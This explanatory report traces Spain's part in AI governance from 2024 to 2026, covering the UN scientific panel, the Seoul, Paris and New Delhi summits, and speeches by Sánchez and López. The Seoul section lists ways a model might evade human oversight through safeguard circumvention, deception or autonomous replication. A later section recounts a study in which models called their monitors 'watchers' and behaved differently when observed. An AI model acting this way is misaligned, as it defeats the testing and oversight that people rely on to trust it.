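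After rejecting the charge that the AI Act was killing innovation, Artigas addressed another objection in the same interview, that Europe can hardly regulate American companies whose models and infrastructure it needs. "We depend on energy companies and we regulate them too," she replied. The comparison shows that dependence doesn't take away the right to regulate. But Europe may have less bargaining power with AI companies, because they can delay or withhold products there, while an energy company can't easily move its power stations elsewhere. As a remedy, Artigas proposed that the EU decide which parts of the AI supply chain it wanted to control, with particular attention to energy and industrial data.

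### From the report to the General Assembly

Three days after the final report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In it they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, the first two of the body's recommendations.

Governments still had to agree on how the scientific panel and the global dialogue would work. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the negotiations, collecting other countries' views and looking for a text that all of them could accept. The job resembled Spain's 2023 presidency of the EU Council, but it involved many more governments and would not produce a binding law. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

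Sánchez joined Guterres in New York for the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September. He said AI is "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable" and listed changes to the labour market, inequality and threats to fundamental rights as risks, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid the following April.

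Spain also got a UN institution, though a more modest one than the agency Artigas had wanted. The UN's digital office agreed to set up an AI division in Valencia to research standards, policies and risk classification after the Spanish government made a voluntary contribution, according to Invest in Spain's *UN to open dedicated Valencia Artificial Intelligence division*. This plan seems to have grown into the UN's AI Governance Laboratory for Humanity, which is based there. The laboratory is meant to intensify the international debate on governing AI, according to the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN's AI Governance Laboratory* (2026). At its opening, Óscar López warned that AI governance would remain an unfulfilled ambition unless governments acted quickly, according to Digital Watch's *Spain urges immediate action on global AI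 governance at UN laboratory launch*.

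## Spain at the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits

Spain's representation became more senior, or at least more visible, over the next three summits. Nobody has publicly identified its delegate in Seoul, but Spain sent a minister to Paris and its prime minister to New Delhi. The agreed texts focused less on safety at each summit. In Seoul, ministers described in some detail how an AI model might escape human oversight, a subject that the New Delhi declaration omitted less than two years later.

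### Seoul, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, the day the EU's governments gave the AI Act their final approval. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration that day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. Spain joined only the Ministerial Statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

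France, Germany and Italy were the only EU countries in the leaders' group, as they had been in the session on safety testing at Bletchley. The leaders also said they wanted an international network for the science of AI safety, built around public institutes that study and test advanced models. According to *The Paris Summit*, Torchio's (2025) commentary for the European Policy Centre, Spain was involved only through the EU, which gave its new AI Office the job of a safety institute.

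The text that Spain did join was much more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models able or inclined to evade human oversight, through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model copies or changes itself without a person's permission.

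At Bletchley, governments had referred only to "issues of control". The Seoul ministers listed behaviours that a laboratory can test for, and distinguished between a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). A model might be able to deceive its testers but rarely try, or it might try often and fail. These problems call for different tests and safeguards.

The ministers' main plan was to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The AI Act uses computing power as its initial test for systemic risk, while the ministers wanted to define dangerous capabilities directly. They also suggested considering a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the larger system around it. They aimed to have proposals to discuss before the Paris summit.

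The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, where those models could pose severe risks. This mattered more for the United States and Britain than for Spain, which had no frontier developer. The ministers planned to share good practice and test data through their safety institutes or similar bodies. The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusion, including access to AI resources for small firms and universities, training for workers, and linguistic diversity. As at Bletchley, there were no penalties for governments that failed to act.

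The statement begins "We, the Ministers of" and lists countries without naming anyone. It is unclear whether the digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, or his secretary of state, Mayte Ledo, took part, or whether Spain sent an ambassador or another official.

Escrivá spoke publicly about AI nine days later, at a Spain–United States forum in Santa Fe. He wanted international institutions such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 to ensure "global minimum standards on AI", to avoid incompatible national rules or gaps between them, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024). He said AI should be transparent, open and centred on people's rights, and cited the AI Act as an example of good practice.

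He also urged countries to prepare for AI by investing in supercomputers, data centres, language models and talent. On the same trip, he and Ledo met the management of Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The ministry's account doesn't mention biological weapons or models that evade oversight, so Escrivá doesn't seem to have emphasised the Seoul statement that month.

### Paris, February 2025

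The French government gave the third summit, on 10–11 February 2025, a much wider agenda that included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. The summit was also used to announce investments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe in his speech, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

Spain signed the Paris summit text. EU governments had voted on whether to endorse it before the summit, in a written procedure that ended on the evening of 6 February. All the delegations, including Spain's, voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

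Torchio complained that the document, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", contained no substantial commitments to AI safety. This was a poor result, since the ministers in Seoul had planned to have proposals on risk thresholds ready by then. A lack of evidence can hardly explain it, because scientists had just published the final version of the International AI Safety Report, which the ministers had said they were looking forward to.

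The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN, according to Torchio. The last objection concerned Spain directly because its ambassador to the UN, Héctor Gómez, and his Costa Rican counterpart, Maritza Chan, were leading the negotiations on the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Both attended the summit for that reason. Gómez held meetings to gather ideas for the negotiations and joined a workshop on global governance, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (2025). He and Chan then went to Geneva to brief other governments and UN agencies.

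The digital minister, Óscar López, also attended. He told the summit that Spain "is one of the main European drivers in AI", according to Ara's *US distances itself from AI regulation* (2025). The Catalan newspaper was not fully convinced, noting that only one Spanish company, the business-travel firm TravelPerk, had joined the alliance of about sixty European companies behind the summit's largest investment pledge. López's claim was stronger for public computing, because Barcelona's supercomputing centre hosts one of the EU-funded "AI factories".

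There is no known comment by López on AI safety from the Paris summit. Two weeks later, he told a Senate committee that Spain's technology policy rested on a "technological humanism" in which "regulation is compatible with competitiveness", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025). This answered Vance's complaint about European rules but did not address the dangers that Spain had acknowledged in Seoul.

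### New Delhi, February 2026

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez represented Spain at the AI Impact Summit, and López travelled with him. Sánchez gave a short speech in English to the plenary on 19 February and spent most of the first half promoting Spain. He said the country ranked sixth in the world for AI adoption and competitiveness, and he praised a bid led by Telefónica to build one of Europe's AI "gigafactories". These are planned computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly four times as many as the existing AI factories.

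In *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario*, Sánchez (2026) then turned to "AI for bad" and named three risks he called "real and growing": "extreme concentration of power, misuse by malicious actors or loss of human control". He added AI's harm to the environment and the risk of massive job losses, and concluded that "the current safeguards fall short".

Sánchez's statement was among the most direct by a Spanish leader at any of the summits. He presented loss of control as a problem that already exists and is getting worse, but did not explain why he thought so or which safeguards were inadequate. He repeated Spain's existing position that governments should act at home, as Spain had with its charter of digital rights and its supervisory agency, and build a global framework through the UN.

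La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2026), the government's own news report, covers the concentration of power, jobs, the environment and military uses of AI, but leaves out the loss of human control and misuse by malicious actors. This was probably an editorial choice about what would interest readers, since the government also published the full transcript, but it suggests that the press office did not consider loss of control the main story.

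Sánchez also mentioned that earlier that month, in A Coruña, Spain had hosted the third REAIM summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. He said military AI was "here to stay" but had to comply with international law.

The leaders' declaration is very different in tone from his speech. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists Spain among the 90 countries that endorsed it, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. The United States and Britain, which did not sign the declaration in Paris, also endorsed this one, as did China and Russia.

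The declaration has seven themes, most of which concern spreading the benefits of AI. They include cheaper access to computing, training for workers, scientific research and energy efficiency. In the passage on security, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies, and welcome a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The governments don't mention loss of control, biological weapons or thresholds for severe risk.

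Spain endorsed a declaration that supported voluntary, industry-led measures in the same week that its prime minister, Sánchez, called existing safeguards inadequate. A government can consistently support a weak text while wanting a stronger one, but the declaration added nothing to the safeguards Sánchez had criticized. Its vagueness may have made it acceptable to so many governments, including that of the United States.

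Many people had hoped that the New Delhi summit would give "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI companies, a credible way to shape the technology. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The EU's representative, Henna Virkkunen, endorsed the declaration and launched a competition to develop large European models, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

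### Sánchez and the "watchers"

Sánchez returned to these themes on 22 April 2026, when the UN Scientific Panel held its first in-person meeting in Spain's lower house of parliament. He spoke for longer and to a more expert audience, mainly about power. In *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, Sánchez (2026) said that a handful of companies were choosing the course of AI, rather than parliaments, elected governments or even the market.

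To support this, he said that five American companies had almost 60% of the generative AI market, and that the United States had 74% of the world's AI computing capacity while the EU had 5%. American private investment in AI had reached $286 billion in 2025, which he put at 14 times Europe's total. He called the result an "oligarchy that only serves its own interests".

Sánchez then asked how much of that money had gone into protecting people from AI. He said he was "sure that amount was minuscule" but gave no figure.

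Near the end he described a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. By his account, the researchers found that advanced models referred to the humans monitoring them as "watchers" in their internal reasoning, and behaved differently when they were aware they were being observed. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the results may overstate how well it will behave once people are using it.

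Sánchez went further and spoke of an AI that "decides for itself when to follow the rules and when to ignore them". That doesn't follow from what he had just described, because a model can respond to signs that it is in a test without having any general policy about when to obey. He argued that governments should do more than watch, saying "We are not going to be 'watchers'", and ended by telling the panel that "the future of our species is at stake. No pressure."

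This remark was the closest Sánchez came in these speeches to discussing existential risk, though he made it partly as a joke. His practical proposals were again about cooperation. He promoted the UN's new AI governance laboratory in Valencia and argued that regulation would be difficult without the support of companies and scientists. He did not propose limits on the most capable models or compulsory tests before their release.

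### López's alliance of middle powers

In May, at a forum on digital rights in Barcelona, López called for an alliance of middle powers that would give countries like Spain some influence. The alliance would build "a third technological path", an alternative to depending on the United States or China. Without it, he warned, the Global South would become "little more than a battery and a database" for five powerful actors, as translated in Mobile World Capital's *Óscar López calls for an alliance with middle powers*.

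López was speaking with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who writes about privacy. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López defiende una alianza con las potencias medias* (2026), he compared AI to the financial products that got out of hand before the 2008 crash. He said he did not want engineers to testify at some future trial that AI had got out of hand too. He also said that people working on AI governance became more convinced they were running late as they learned more. He was alarmed that an AI had discovered vulnerabilities in the financial system.

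Véliz agreed that the argument was about power, but she was less impressed by the technology. She called AI an unreliable product that uses too much energy, and compared its predictions to those of a medieval astrologer. In her view, much of the danger is that people obey these predictions, and the executives behind them, when they shouldn't. This is almost the opposite of worrying that models are too capable to control, though both concerns would justify more oversight.

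López described the alliance in more detail in a September lecture at Mexico's national university. He wanted Spain and Mexico to work with countries such as Japan on compatible data, open models and shared supercomputing, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López* (2026). He also asked who or what would be at the centre of the AI universe, and offered three unwelcome possibilities: a duopoly of great powers, "technofascism", or "a wild and autonomous AI".

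The alliance addresses the first two possibilities better than the third. If more countries have their own models and computers, a few companies will have less power over those countries. But this doesn't by itself make a powerful model controllable, and developers can't recall open models once other people have downloaded them.

Like Artigas that month, López was impatient with the sudden alarm about advanced AI. He mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed concern about the recent attack on Hugging Face. López was glad that Altman had become aware of the problem, but thought that disinformation, deepfakes of children and data centres' water use should have troubled him much earlier.

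The UN remained the main forum for Spain's diplomacy. López was due to take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to Europa Press' *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026). In Mexico, he called for the UN to recover its role as a referee.

### Warning about AI while investing in it

The Spanish government promoted AI as energetically as it warned about it. In the same speech, Sánchez made the case for the gigafactory bid and warned of the loss of human control. In February he wanted Spain "at the forefront of this transformation", but in April he said its ambition was "not to participate in the artificial intelligence race". In Barcelona, López said the government had committed more than €30 billion to areas including chip factories, AI companies and university posts. If the dangers are as serious as the government says, it is fair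 to ask why Spain should help build more of the technology.

The government usually argues that regulation and investment support each other. López said in June that a commitment to regulating AI, "far from driving investment away, makes us more competitive", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López afirma que “apostar por la regulación de la IA* (2026). In Barcelona he had argued that banking rules had not made banks less competitive, and that the same could be true of AI. Spain's aim was to build the most trustworthy model, even if others were faster or cheaper.

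This mostly answers industry's objection that rules scare off investors. Someone worried about loss of control wants to know instead whether the investment itself adds to the danger. The government's best argument on that question is about independence. "We don't want Europe to be just a user of Artificial Intelligence," López said in La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges Europe to lead its own AI model* (2025). A country with its own computers and experts can test models itself and has more bargaining power with foreign companies.

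The argument is reasonable, but it is much stronger for concentration of power than for loss of control. A badly designed model could escape oversight in a Spanish data centre as easily as in an American one. Whether Spanish investment reduces that risk depends on how much of it pays for testing and safety research, and López did not separate these from the rest in his Barcelona list.

"We know the risks and we are acting," López said there in May, citing as one example a recently approved decree to make data centres more sustainable and discourage speculation. In October, however, the government still hoped to approve its royal decree on data centres "shortly", before the general election of 29 November, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N* (2026). López may have been referring to an earlier stage of the same measure.

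The government continued to promote both the safety and the use of AI into the autumn. On 14 September López said there was no need to fear innovation and argued for controlling AI's risks without giving up its potential, according to El Plural's *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026). A week later Sánchez announced a 12-month plan to guarantee the safety and governance of AI and speed up its adoption by Spanish companies, according to El Español's *Pedro Sánchez busca impulsar un nuevo contrato social para la IA* (2026).

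Sánchez may not be in office to carry out the plan. He lost the November election, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *Sánchez pierde la presidencia del Gobierno tras caer el PSOE*. He resigned as leader of the Socialist party but stayed on as acting prime minister, according to RTVE's *¿Qué competencias tiene el Gobierno en funciones?* (2026). This leaves most of the plan's twelve months to whoever governs next.
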